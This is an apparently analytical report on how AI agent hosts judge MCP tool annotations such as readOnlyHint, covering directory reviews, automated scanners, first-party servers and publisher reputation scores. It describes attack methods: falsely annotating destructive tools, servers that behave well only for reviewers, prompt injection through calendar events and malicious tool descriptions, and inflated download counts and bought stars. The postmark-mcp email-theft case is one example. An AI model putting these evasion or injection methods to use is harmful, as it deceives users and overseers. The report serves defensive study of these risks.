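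Claude shows a reminder before a user connects a Community connector, but after that the connector's tools run the same way under either label. If a publisher declares a tool read-only, the tool could therefore run without the user confirming each call, even if no one at Anthropic has tried it. Anthropic's policy requires descriptions to match what a tool does, but this does little to deter a publisher who doesn't expect anyone to check.

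The closer review might miss a false annotation too. It checks that every tool returns a successful response when called with valid parameters, and `sync_contacts` would. Anthropic's directory policy requires the developer to provide the testing account and fill it with sample data. If the sample address book has no duplicates, the tool deletes nothing. A dishonest developer could leave the duplicates out on purpose, or write the server to recognise the reviewer's account and behave well there. OpenAI's reviewers also log in to a demonstration account the publisher supplies and run test prompts the publisher wrote.

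Reviewers could make this test much harder to pass by filling the account themselves with duplicates, empty fields and other awkward data, then comparing its contents before and after each call to a tool marked read-only. Any difference would show that the annotation is false. This would catch the deletion in `sync_contacts`, but it would miss effects outside the account and servers that recognise reviewers.

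Reading the code would be more thorough, but neither directory requires it for a remote server, and the operator could run different code anyway.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI vouches for what it lists. Under Anthropic's directory terms, developers promise the company that their software complies with its policy and agree to cover its losses from claims about the software. Anthropic accepts no duty to monitor them. Developers make the compliance promise to Anthropic, not to the user, which matters when someone seeks compensation. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time, for any reason.

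### Changes after a review

A review covers a server as it was on the day of the review. A developer can add, change or remove tools in a listed connector by updating the server, and Anthropic does not require a new submission. An earlier version of the same guidance, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, stated that "there is no scheduled re-review". The current page omits that phrase, and Anthropic's policy refers to "initial and ongoing reviews", but the company has not committed to a schedule.

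Anthropic's directory requires a reviewer to approve changes to the tagline, icon and tool names on a listing page, but not changes to what a tool does. Anthropic checks plugins, which can contain local servers, more strictly. It repeats its automatic scan whenever the developer releases new files, and keeps offering the old version if the new one fails.

OpenAI used to require developers to resubmit an app for review before changing a tool's name, inputs or description, according to a rule quoted in another forum post, *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. OpenAI has since replaced this rule with automated scans, which also cover annotations. Changes now reach users sooner, but a person may never review them.

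This system, like a frozen snapshot, can keep a false declaration in place even when the publisher is honest. A developer might change a read-only `sync_contacts` tool so that it deletes duplicates, and correctly set `readOnlyHint` to false. The new code runs at once, but ChatGPT keeps the old annotation until OpenAI has found and checked the change. OpenAI warns developers about this gap and tells them to keep their servers compatible with the published definition in the meantime. The safest way is to release the deletion as a new tool, which stays unavailable until it passes review.

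OpenAI does not require a new review for server-only changes that keep to the published definition, so it relies on the publisher to judge whether a change does.

### Catalogues of local servers and company allowlists

A catalogue of local servers can avoid part of this problem, because its reviewers can read the same code that the user will run. Docker's MCP Catalog distributes servers as containers, and reviewers examine new code before each update. Docker also builds and signs many of the containers itself. In its contribution guide, Docker has asked publishers for a suitable licence and a working build, but not for annotations. A reviewer might well notice that `sync_contacts` deletes contacts, but have no instruction to compare this with `readOnlyHint`.

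Microsoft announced requirements for MCP servers on Windows in May 2025. They include signed code, a verified package identity, security testing, a declaration of the privileges the server needs, and tool definitions that cannot change while the server is running. These rules deal mainly with who published a server and whether it has changed. Like the permissions in ETDI, the declared privileges could also reveal that a tool has been falsely annotated as read-only.

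An employer can also keep an allowlist of servers that employees may use. The maintainers of the official registry expected companies with strict security requirements to build private catalogues from its data. The frozen snapshots in ChatGPT's workspaces work similarly.

An employer is in some ways a better reviewer than a public directory. It has far fewer servers to examine, can test them on data that resembles its own, knows which effects would be harmful, and bears the loss if it makes a mistake. But its allowlist must identify each server by something an impostor cannot copy. If the allowlist matches servers by a name in a configuration file, another server can use an approved name, much as attackers could reuse an approved entry in Cursor.

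### How reliable automated scanners are

Anthropic, OpenAI and ClawHub all depend on automated scans because they receive far more submissions and updates than people could examine. There is good reason to doubt the publicly available scanners.

*Rethinking MCP Security*, a July 2026 study, ran existing scanners on MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 servers, more than 37,000 of which could be tested while running. Schipper (2026) summarises the results in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*. The scanners reported 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often disagreed about the same server.

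An alert that applies to nearly every server is almost useless for choosing between them, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flagged)

The first factor on the right cannot exceed 1, and P(flagged) is 0.9689, so a flagged server is at most 1 / 0.9689, or about 1.03, times as likely to be harmful as a server picked at random. If 2% of all servers were harmful, an alert would raise the estimate to no more than 2.06%. A host could learn more from an alert's severity than from its presence.

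Even a correct alert may not show whether a server's annotations are accurate. Many scanners look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an outsider could exploit, and a server with secure code can still have a false `readOnlyHint`.

The opposite error, missing a malicious server, is just as common. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues built 120 malicious servers. The scanner mcp-scan, one of the first made for MCP, caught four of them. It mainly searched tool descriptions for suspicious instructions, so it could miss attacks in the code.

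Agent Scan, the successor to mcp-scan, raised alerts for about a quarter of the inconsistent tools in Shi, Zhang and colleagues' test. That test used ordinary faulty tools instead of purpose-built malicious ones, so comparing its result with mcp-scan's earlier one doesn't show how much the program improved. DCIChecker did far better on the same kind of fault, but it needs the source code, which a directory of remote servers may not have. Its high scores also come from tools whose faults were mostly honest mistakes. A malicious publisher can revise code until a scanner finds nothing before submitting it.

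Scanners also miss problems of ownership. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub had already been using two automated systems between February and May 2026 to screen skills, another kind of listing that consists of written instructions for agents. Such systems look for malicious content, so they would not detect that a harmless plugin under an official name belongs to an unrelated party.

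### Servers that a scanner never read

A clean result can be as misleading as an alert. Schipper runs his own scanner, which had indexed 74,101 servers by 6 September 2026 and placed 63% of them in its lowest risk band. He points out that most displays show a reassuring green whether a scanner checked a server and found nothing or never checked it at all. His site replaces a good grade with "insufficient evidence" if the scanner has not read the server's source code. This applied to 1,944 servers.

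Even when Schipper's program has read a server, the server may deserve less confidence than its grade suggests. The program also searches tools for signs of powerful permissions, and found none on 82% of the servers whose tools it had recorded. But it searches by matching keywords, so it can miss a tool such as `sync_contacts`, whose name contains no alarming word. Of the program's 45,525 safety findings, 24,373 came from a single code pattern of the lowest severity.

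Grades also go out of date. The servers in Schipper's index released an average of 3,657 new versions a day during the previous month, and 20,417 of his grades were stale, compared with 43,583 that were current. A directory that displays a scan result should therefore show the version scanned and the date of the scan. The operator of a remote server can change its code without changing the version number, so for these servers users can rely only on the date.

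### When a badge attracts the wrong publishers

A weak review can be worse than none. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), economist Benjamin Edelman compared the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors with independent safety ratings of the same sites. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites, so it was not only because simple, harmless sites rarely have seals.

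Edelman attributes the pattern to adverse selection. Dubious sites are more likely to seek a seal because they gain more from it than sites that people already trust, and TRUSTe granted seals without much checking. Sites certified by the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter, did not show the same pattern.

A simple model shows when this would happen in a tool directory. Suppose that a share *u* of unreliable publishers apply for a listing, and a share *g* of reliable ones. The review accepts all the reliable applicants and rejects a share *r* of the unreliable ones. Listed publishers are then less reliable than unlisted ones if

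u × (1 − r) > g.

If unreliable publishers are twice as likely as reliable ones to apply for a listing, the review has to reject more than half of the unreliable ones before a listing suggests that a publisher is reliable. The scanner that caught 4 of 120 malicious servers would fall far short of this, and so would one that caught a quarter of them.

Anthropic's Community listings come closest to meeting Edelman's conditions. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a server, passing an automatic scan is enough by default, and a false read-only annotation can spare the publisher's users some prompts. However, Claude shows users a warning that nobody has reviewed the connector in depth, which reduces what a dishonest publisher gains from being listed. Anthropic chooses the candidates for the Verified label and developers cannot apply, so unreliable publishers cannot select themselves, although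 they can try to make a connector look useful.

OpenAI's identity check should deter unreliable publishers more than reliable ones, because a publisher who has to use a verified name cannot easily return under another after a removal, while an honest business loses little by giving its name. The check lowers *u* even if OpenAI detects no false annotations.

A certifier's income can also affect how strict it is. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified, so it would have lost money by rejecting them. Anthropic tells prospective partners that listing in its directory is free, so it loses no fee when it rejects a server. But it still benefits from a large directory, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

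In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped its promised annual reviews of websites in more than 1,000 cases over seven years, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The websites had kept displaying a seal that suggested a recent review. A directory that checks a server once and leaves the badge in place creates the same false impression, even if it never promised to check again.

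It is unknown whether adverse selection already affects tool directories. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often safe-side declarations are false among listed and unlisted tools of the same kind, which none of the studies described here did. The researchers would need to call the tools from their own accounts, because neither a listing nor an annotation shows what a remote server does.

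## First-party and third-party servers

A host that can't test a remote server might still trust its annotations more if the server is run by the company whose service the tool acts on. OpenAI tells developers who connect its models to MCP servers to "pick official servers hosted by the service providers themselves". Its example is the payment company Stripe, which runs its own server at mcp.stripe.com. People often call such a server "first-party", but the term has two other common meanings, and each gives a host a different reason to trust the annotations.

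### Three meanings of "first-party"

A first-party server is usually one run by the operator of the service it acts on. Examples are Stripe's server and Google's server for its database service BigQuery. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists the BigQuery server's address, which is on BigQuery's own domain, and publicly documents its tools.

"First-party" can also mean that one organisation runs both the host and the server, as when a company builds an assistant for its staff and connects it to an internal directory. The term can also describe a tool that ships with the host, such as the preset server for working with files in Cherry Studio, an open-source chat application. Shipping a tool shows that the host's maker chose it, but someone else may have written it.

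A community wrapper has none of these connections. Its developer writes a server that passes requests to someone else's service, as the independent developer of `sync_contacts` does.

Some tools are first-party in one sense and third-party in another, because they come from the host's maker but not from the company that runs the service. OpenAI's connectors to services such as Gmail and Dropbox are an example. The reference pages of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, describe them as "OpenAI-maintained MCP wrappers". OpenAI gave priority to services without an official remote server, and has deprecated the connectors for models released after 1 September 2026.

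| Server | Does the service's operator run it? | Does the host's maker supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe's server, in another company's host | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's documentation server, through OpenAI's API | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Gmail connector, through OpenAI's API | No | Yes |
| Cherry Studio's preset file server | No outside service | Yes |
| The independent developer's contacts server | No | No |

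### What the operator of a service adds

Suppose two servers offer `sync_contacts` with the same false `readOnlyHint`. The contacts company runs one, and the independent developer runs the other.

The company already holds the address book and could read or delete every entry without a tool, so a malicious tool would give it no new power. The developer gets access only when a user connects the server, so publishing a tool could be a way to steal contacts. Deliberate harm is therefore less likely from the company. An accidental deletion by either one's tool would lose the father's number, but the company might restore it from a backup, which the developer probably couldn't do. In the rule for skipping prompts, a good backup lowers *L*, the loss if the harm happens.

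This argument applies only to data inside the service. A tool's input schema can include fields for other details from the conversation, and OpenAI advises developers to review and log the data they send to any server.

The company can also find out exactly what its own service does. This makes no difference in the original example, because the developer's code merges the duplicates. But suppose the developer's code only sends a "sync" request, and the company's service does the merging. The developer would then depend on the company's documentation, and the company could add the merging later without telling anyone.

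A wrapper's declaration can therefore be wrong about the wrapper's code or about the service behind it. If these errors have chances *a* and *b* and are independent, then

P(false declaration) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

With invented values of 2% for *a* and 3% for *b*, the result is about 4.9%. If the company's staff have the same 2% error rate for their server but only 0.5% for their service, the result is about 2.5%.

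However, staff don't always know what their colleagues have changed. Shi and colleagues note that descriptions can stop matching code without malice, because documentation goes stale or features change gradually. The team that writes the company's MCP server might not hear that another team has changed how the service handles duplicates.

The company behind a first-party server has a name the user knows, and the user has usually accepted its terms of service. A check of domain control can link the server to that name. A third-party developer may be known only by an account name and have no contract with the user. The company may also keep better records. Salesforce's *General Best Practices* guide warns customers that a custom proxy around Salesforce's ordinary interfaces removes request-level records that its hosted MCP server would keep. Similarly, if a third-party wrapper deleted a contact,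 the contacts company might see the deletion but not the tool or the declaration that led to it.

The company's own records are harder to trust in a dispute because the user is complaining about the company. The Agentic AI Foundation says a system's record of its own activity is "exactly as trustworthy as the party who kept it".

Finally, the company would lose customers if it became known for deleting contacts, while the developer could abandon the project and start another. The risk of losing customers deters lies more than carelessness. It also works only if users notice the harm, and someone who finds a phone number missing six months later may never connect it to the tool.

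The company also has a commercial reason to declare its tools safe, because fewer prompts make its service easier to use through an agent. Salesforce warns customers that a query tool without `readOnlyHint` will trigger unnecessary prompts. An honest company can reduce prompts with accurate annotations, but when it makes mistakes, the incentive favours labelling a risky tool as safe over labelling a safe tool as risky.

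First-party status can also vary between tools on the same server. Salesforce states that its "platform tools ship with accurate annotation values", but customers can add custom tools, which they must annotate themselves. A host that trusts everything on a Salesforce server therefore trusts declarations that Salesforce didn't write. Salesforce runs every call with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection, which stops a tool from changing records that the user couldn't change. These permissions wouldn't protect the father's number, because users can delete their own contacts.

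### When the host's maker supplies the tool

A developer who writes both a host and its tools can read the tools' code, so they don't have to rely on someone else's description of what the tools do. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a team building an agent and its tools together declares the tools' properties as part of the design. A host developer who writes adapters for other tools can also attach properties to each one. They add that neither approach carries over well to a shared interface, where a host receives only the information the interface transmits.

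The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that an organisation running both the server and the host put its private annotations in `_meta`, an existing field for custom metadata. Its own host can act on them, and other companies' hosts will ignore them.

A company that runs both the host and the server can also more easily decide which one asks the user for confirmation, and check that at least one does. A server can't normally detect whether the host has already asked. Yao and colleagues found a server for QGIS, a mapping program, that skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect hosts to control destructive calls. But most of the hosts in their study don't ask for confirmation by default.

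When a host's maker wraps someone else's service, it knows no more about that service than an independent developer with the same documentation. It may also hold broader permissions than its tools need. Five of the six tools in OpenAI's Gmail connector search or read mail, yet they require permission to modify the mailbox, so users must rely on OpenAI's code not to change anything. The file tools in OpenAI's Google Drive connector require only read permission, so Google should refuse an attempted change even if the connector's code has a bug.

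### Evidence on official and community declarations

None of the studies described so far compares how often official and community annotations are true. The closest evidence is Afsar's finding that tools in a random sample lacked annotations more often than tools in a hand-picked set. Afsar attributes the gap to the reference servers in the hand-picked set, which tend to have annotations. But that set also included popular community servers, and only 16 of its 24 servers started. Afsar also didn't check whether the annotations were true.

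Reference servers are also "official" in a different sense, because they come from the protocol's own project and not necessarily from the operators of the services they use. Spring AI Community's *Default MCP Catalog*, a set of ready-made server entries, labels Stripe's server "vendor-official" but describes two servers from the protocol's own repository as community servers. Researchers comparing "official" and "community" servers would need to define those terms.

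Shi and colleagues don't break down their inconsistent tools by publisher type, and their method can't check a remote server whose code is private. A fairer comparison would pair an operator's server with a community wrapper for the same service, then call matching tools on identical test accounts.

Until someone does this, a host that trusts first-party declarations more than third-party ones relies on the argument from incentives and knowledge. That argument is strongest as a reason to expect less deliberate deception. It is a much weaker reason to expect fewer ordinary mistakes, which probably account for many false declarations.

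### How hosts use a server's origin

The MCP maintainers reported in a March 2026 post that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. They thought that annotations from a company's internal servers could drive its policy, while those from a random server on the internet were "informational at best". They described this kind of graduated trust as "more of a design opportunity than a widely shipped feature".

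Installation is a weak sign that a user trusts a server's tool annotations, because the user is usually approving something else. When a user installs an app in Slack, the workplace messaging service, the consent screen lists the app's permissions and the addresses of any outside MCP servers it connects to. In some workspaces, an administrator has to approve the app first. An address can help someone recognise the server's operator, but accepting it doesn't mean they have judged any tool's annotations.

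By November, Yao and colleagues had found only a few exceptions based on a tool's origin among 41 open-source hosts. Crush, a coding agent, prompts the user before ordinary calls but exempts five tools that come from Docker's MCP Gateway. Cherry Studio, by contrast, prompts the user before certain calls to its own preset file server, which is off by default, but not before ordinary calls to servers that users add.

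OpenAI's API lets developers set trust for each server or tool. It requests approval for every call by default, but a developer who trusts a server can turn approvals off for all its tools or only for named ones. For example, a developer could skip approval for a contact search but keep it for `sync_contacts`, even on the company's own server. These settings rely on the developer's judgement, so they don't require trusting any annotations.

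According to Hartherz's *Claude*, a short guide to giving connectors read-only access, Claude groups a connector's tools in its settings. Users can block the whole group of tools that write or delete. If the grouping follows the server's annotations, however, a `sync_contacts` tool falsely annotated as read-only would appear in the read-only group and remain available after the user blocked the write and delete group.

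Settings for companies depend more on a server's origin, though usually on who configured it rather than who published it. Anthropic lets a company deploy a managed list of servers for Claude Code. By default, this list blocks both servers that come with plugins and connectors that Claude Code fetches from users' Claude accounts. It also blocks connectors that the company's administrators set up elsewhere, unless they turn on a separate setting. Allowlists and denylists still apply to those connectors. Claude Desktop automatically connects to every managed Model Context Protocol server at launch.

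These controls determine which servers may connect, but not whose annotations to believe. An administrator may approve a community wrapper because staff need it, while doubting that its developer annotated every tool correctly. A host could record approval of a server separately from trust in its annotations, so that approving the server wouldn't automatically turn off any prompts.

TYPO3, a system for managing websites, avoids the problem by giving no remote server this kind of trust. It treats every remote tool as one that writes data, whatever the server declares, and an administrator has to enable imported tools one at a time. A careless or dishonest publisher therefore can't get a tool classified as read-only, but TYPO3 also ignores an accurate `readOnlyHint` from a service's own operator.

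To recognise first-party servers automatically and reliably, a host would need a list of official addresses from the service operators or from a catalogue that had checked with them. Comparing the server's domain with the service's would work for BigQuery but could fail for GitHub, whose official server is at githubcopilot.com. Names are even less reliable, because strangers can copy them, as someone did with the email company Postmark's server.

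### What first-party status does not protect against

A first-party tool can behave exactly as declared and still return text that a stranger wrote. A calendar company's tool for reading events may be read-only, but anyone who can send the user an invitation can write text that the model will read. The same could happen with the notes in a shared contact. The model may mistake instructions in this text for the user's own.

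The MCP maintainers, following the programmer Simon Willison, warn that an attacker can use such text to steal data if the agent can also read private information and send information out. They cite researchers who demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The calendar tool's `readOnlyHint` could have been accurate throughout the attack. The host might not learn of the danger from `openWorldHint` either, since OpenAI's directory treats a tool confined to a private account as closed.

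A more specific label would help. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises websites that offer tools to browser agents to consider adding `untrustedContentHint` to any tool that returns user-generated or outside content. A host could then restrict what the agent does after reading the result, even when the website is trustworthy.

An intruder who takes over an operator's server also gains the trust that hosts place in it. The domain and certificate remain correct, and a host that skips prompts for first-party tools will keep skipping them. Because many customers use the same server, the intruder could reach all of them at once. A community wrapper doesn't avoid this risk, since it still depends on the operator's service and adds a second organisation that an intruder could attack.

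The host typically gives the model the descriptions of all tools available in a session together, so text in a third-party server's description can influence when the model calls a first-party tool or what data it passes to it. Willison (2025) relays a warning that a malicious server can override or intercept calls meant for a trusted one. The first-party server may receive an ordinary request with the user's valid login and be unable to detect what prompted it.

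None of the operator's safeguards addresses harmful text in another server's metadata. The operator's declaration may be true and its definition unchanged while that text is present. The risk also grows with the number of servers. If, for illustration, each of 20 servers independently had a 1% chance of carrying such text, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Replacing one wrapper with an official server would barely change that chance.

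Splitting a task into separate requests reduces the exposure. For example, OpenAI suggests using two requests to compare a company's public announcement with private customer records. The first can use only web search, and the relevant facts from it are passed to the second, which can use only the internal customer search. Text from the web can still reach the second request through those facts, but the model can't send customer records out in a web query.

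### Why a server cannot vouch for itself

Proposal 1487 would add a `trustedHint` annotation to MCP. If a server could use it to mark its own tools as trusted, the host would face a worse version of the problem it has with `readOnlyHint`.

An honest publisher sets `readOnlyHint` to true for some tools and false for others, so each value is informative to a host that trusts the publisher. The same publisher would presumably set `trustedHint` to true for all its tools. The hint would add no information for a host that already trusts the server, and a host that doesn't trust it would have no reason to rely on the hint.

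The hint could even count slightly against a server. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of servers are malicious and all of them set `trustedHint` to true, while only 60% of honest servers bother to. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a server with the hint is malicious is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.60) ≈ 1.7%,

compared with 1% before the host saw the hint.

A dishonest publisher has little to gain from making a host more careful, so a host can act on a warning such as `untrustedContentHint` even when it doesn't know the publisher. The absence of this hint is not evidence that the content is safe. A `trustedHint` value of false could be useful as a warning in the same way.

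A statement from someone other than the server's publisher could also be informative. The contacts company might confirm that a server is its own, or an employer might approve the server. The host would then be trusting the company or the employer, so it should get the statement directly from them or check their signature on it. It can't do either with a true-or-false value that the server fills in.

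MCP has not adopted `trustedHint`. The maintainers listed it with the status "Proposal" in March 2026, but MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, doesn't include it among the four proposals under active discussion. It was also missing from MCP's index of accepted and final proposals in late November. Under current MCP rules, a proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant rather than rejected, and its author can revive it by finding a sponsor. This rule would apply to Proposal 1487 unless it has found a sponsor.

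The charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group still lists how annotations should interact with trust as an open question, and the group can only recommend changes to the standard.

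## Reputation scores for tool publishers

A host that knows little about a publisher can still check how the publisher's tools have behaved for other people. A reputation system collects evidence of past conduct and turns it into a score, ranking or badge. The usual inputs don't directly measure whether a tool's declarations are true.

| Input | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
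| Ratings and reviews | Whether users were satisfied | Publishers can write their own |
| Downloads | How often somebody fetched the package | Scripts can fetch it too |
| Stars | How many GitHub accounts marked a project as interesting | Merchants sell them |
| Age | How long the account or package has existed | An attacker can wait, or take over an old account |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed and traced to the tool | Unnoticed harm is missing |

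Ratings can even reward a false read-only annotation, since users may prefer a tool that prompts them less often.

### A score from good and bad reports

The beta reputation formula is a simple way to combine reports. For a publisher with *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, the score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The score estimates the chance that the next use will go well. The host first treats every possible success rate θ, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After reports arrive, Bayes' rule gives each rate a weight proportional to θ^r × (1 − θ)^s. These weights form a beta distribution, whose mean is the formula above. This is equivalent to starting every publisher with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one.

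| Publisher | Good reports | Bad reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| New, with three satisfied users | 3 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Established, no complaints | 300 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Established, three complaints | 300 | 3 | 0.987 |

A score of 0.997 implies that about 1 use in 300 will go badly. That is well above the break-even chance of harm in the earlier example of when to skip a prompt, which was 1 in 2,500. A publisher would need about 2,500 good reports and no bad ones to reach that level. The formula also counts every bad report equally, whether the tool was slow or deleted an address book, so a host should keep a separate score for reports of undeclared effects.

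### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a tool does harm on a fixed share *p* of uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − p)^n. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the harm rate is about **3/n**. After 300 harmless uses, the bound is 1%. The same formula gives the earlier bound of 1 in 2,500 after 7,500 harmless calls.

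The record also has to come from uses similar to the user's own and from a tool that has not changed since, so strictly speaking, the count should restart with each release.

The bound fails against a malicious publisher, who can change *p* at any time. If 1% of publishers plan to behave well for 300 uses and then steal data, all of them will have a clean record after 300 uses, and so will most of the honest publishers. A host that sees a clean record still faces at least a 1% chance that the publisher is planning a theft. Requiring a longer record forces an attacker to maintain a working tool for longer, but the tool also gains users in that time, which makes the eventual attack more profitable.

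### The short clean record of postmark-mcp

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, an npm package named postmark-mcp, let an AI assistant send email through the company Postmark. Its publisher had copied Postmark's own server from GitHub and released it on npm under the same name. The publisher later added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address on another domain.

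| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September | The publisher uploads version 1.0.0 |
| 15–17 September | Further versions, up to 1.0.15, work as described |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 adds the hidden copy; version 1.0.18, the last one noted, appears the same day |
| 25 September | Snyk publishes a warning, and the package is no longer on npm |
| 26 September | A public database of malicious packages adds an entry |

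The publisher of postmark-mcp released all of the package's flawless versions within about two days, according to the dates in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), although the case is often described as one of trust built up over a long time. Koi Security counted 15 of these versions and Postmark repeated the number, but 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 would be 16 if the publisher skipped none. A host that treated the number of releases as a sign of maturity would have been badly misled, while one that required a package to be a month old would have avoided the attack.

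The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which fits Koi Security's figure of 1,500 a week. Koi Security also guessed that 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. If a reputation system had counted every download as a good report, the package's beta score would have been 1,644/1,645, or 0.9994.

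The publisher's wider reputation also looked good. Koi Security describes a software engineer who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, and the npm account held 31 other packages. The copied files named someone else as the author. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies that person as a Postmark employee who had created the separate, legitimate project. A score based on the author's name in the files would have credited the package with that employee's record.

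The added line was in the code that sends the email, so the tool definitions stayed the same and a pin would still have matched. The code Snyk published sets no annotations on any tool. Even complete and accurate annotations would not have revealed the theft, because MCP has no annotation for sending a copy of the user's data to the publisher.

### Fake identities and fresh starts

Reputation systems usually treat each reviewer as a separate person. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many identities to outvote everyone else. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

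The beta formula has no protection against fake reports. A publisher with ten bad reports and no good ones has a score of 1/12, or 0.08. The publisher can raise it to 209/220, or 0.95, by adding 208 fake good reports. Fake bad reports can lower a competitor's score in the same way.

A publisher can also abandon a bad record and start again under another name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) found that people who can change names freely can still cooperate to a large degree if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established good reputations. If newcomers were treated as well as everyone else, a cheat could escape punishment by changing names.

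Friedman and Resnick modelled this as a game in which many players meet at random, live for a limited time, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that no player gains by leaving, sustains significantly more cooperation than the one where newcomers accept worse treatment at first. A better scoring rule therefore can't remove this disadvantage for honest newcomers as long as new names are free.

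In the beta formula, a higher starting score treats harmless newcomers better but can reward publishers for abandoning a bad record. A publisher with 100 good and 10 bad reports has a score of 0.90, so returning as a newcomer with 0.50 would lower its score. A host might think 0.50 is too harsh, since most tools are harmless, and start everyone with 97 good and 3 bad imaginary reports. Newcomers then get 0.97, but the same publisher gets 197/210, or 0.94, and would benefit from starting again.

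A host that makes newcomers earn trust keeps asking the user before each call, even when a new publisher declares a tool read-only. At $0.10 per prompt, the 7,500 harmless uses from the earlier calculation would cost the publisher's users $750. Many users would probably switch to another tool before the publisher reached 7,500 uses, so an honest newcomer might never build the record that would end the prompts.

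Reputation gives a selfish publisher a reason to behave only if

q × R > G,

where *G* is the gain from misbehaving, *q* is the chance that someone detects it and reports it, and *R* is what the publisher would lose along with the reputation. *R* can't be much more than the cost of building an equally good reputation under a new name. For postmark-mcp, whose publisher copied the code and needed two days to release the clean versions, that cost was small unless the publisher valued the personal name attached to it. Cheap fake reviews reduce *R* further.

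### Bought stars and inflated downloads

Stars influence which projects developers choose, and GitHub sorts the servers in its MCP registry partly by popularity. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns:

- An account stars one project, does almost nothing else and then goes quiet.
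- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same group of at least 10 projects, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each project within 30 days.

One study found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on GitHub and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. The problem peaked in July 2024, when 16.66% of projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had such campaigns.

He et al. couldn't confirm that any particular star was fake, but other evidence supports their method for detecting fake stars. The method detected 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of all the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

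Fake stars attracted real users for less than two months and were a liability after that. Only 78 of the projects reached GitHub's list of trending projects, and only 229 had a linked package in a software registry. The data end a month after MCP's launch, so the study doesn't show how many MCP servers have bought stars.

Faked downloads have had a more direct effect on agents. In March 2026 the security company Silverfort found that anyone could increase a skill's download count on ClawHub, the catalogue for OpenClaw agents, by calling a function that its developers had left open by mistake. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how researchers published a skill for Microsoft Outlook that secretly reported each user's name and network domain. They sent more than 20,000 requests to the open function, and the skill rose to the top of its category.

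Over the next six days, users' agents ran the skill about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. The number of people affected was probably lower, since an agent can run a skill repeatedly. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendars, it picked theirs and explained that the skill had the highest score, which depended partly on downloads.

ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report, but a download count remains weak evidence. The ordinary download process counted one download of a skill per user or internet address per hour, so an attacker with 100 addresses could have added 2,400 downloads a day without using the flaw.

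Other people had already exploited ClawHub's rankings. ClawSouls describes an experiment in which the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used bots to inflate the downloads of a skill with a hidden backdoor to more than 4,000, making it first in the catalogue. Developers in seven countries ran it. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, found a real attacker whose skills had almost 7,000 downloads and were among the most popular on the site. The attacker had published some of these skills many times, including 28 versions of one.

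### Why users rarely report false declarations

Even with honest reviewers, reputation scores catch some faults better than others. Users notice when a tool fails to do what its description says, which was the most common inconsistency in Shi, Zhang and colleagues' survey, but they are much less likely to notice an undisclosed effect. When postmark-mcp sent an email, it reported success and named the intended recipient but not the hidden one. Koi Security discovered the theft when its automated system flagged a change in the package's behaviour, not through a user complaint.

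Unreported harm inflates a score if the system counts every use without a report as a good one. If `sync_contacts` deletes something on 200 of 10,000 uses and users report 10 of the deletions, the system records 9,990 good uses and 10 bad ones, for a score of 0.999. With complete reports, the score would be 0.98. The actual harm rate is 20 times the reported rate.

The bound from a clean record weakens in the same way. If users report only a share *f* of harmful uses, *n* uses without a complaint show only that the harm rate is below about

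3 / (n × f).

If *f* is 5%, a tool with 300 uses and no complaints could still cause harm in up to 20% of uses. A host can't correct for this unless it knows *f*, which is hard to measure because it depends on harm that nobody reported.

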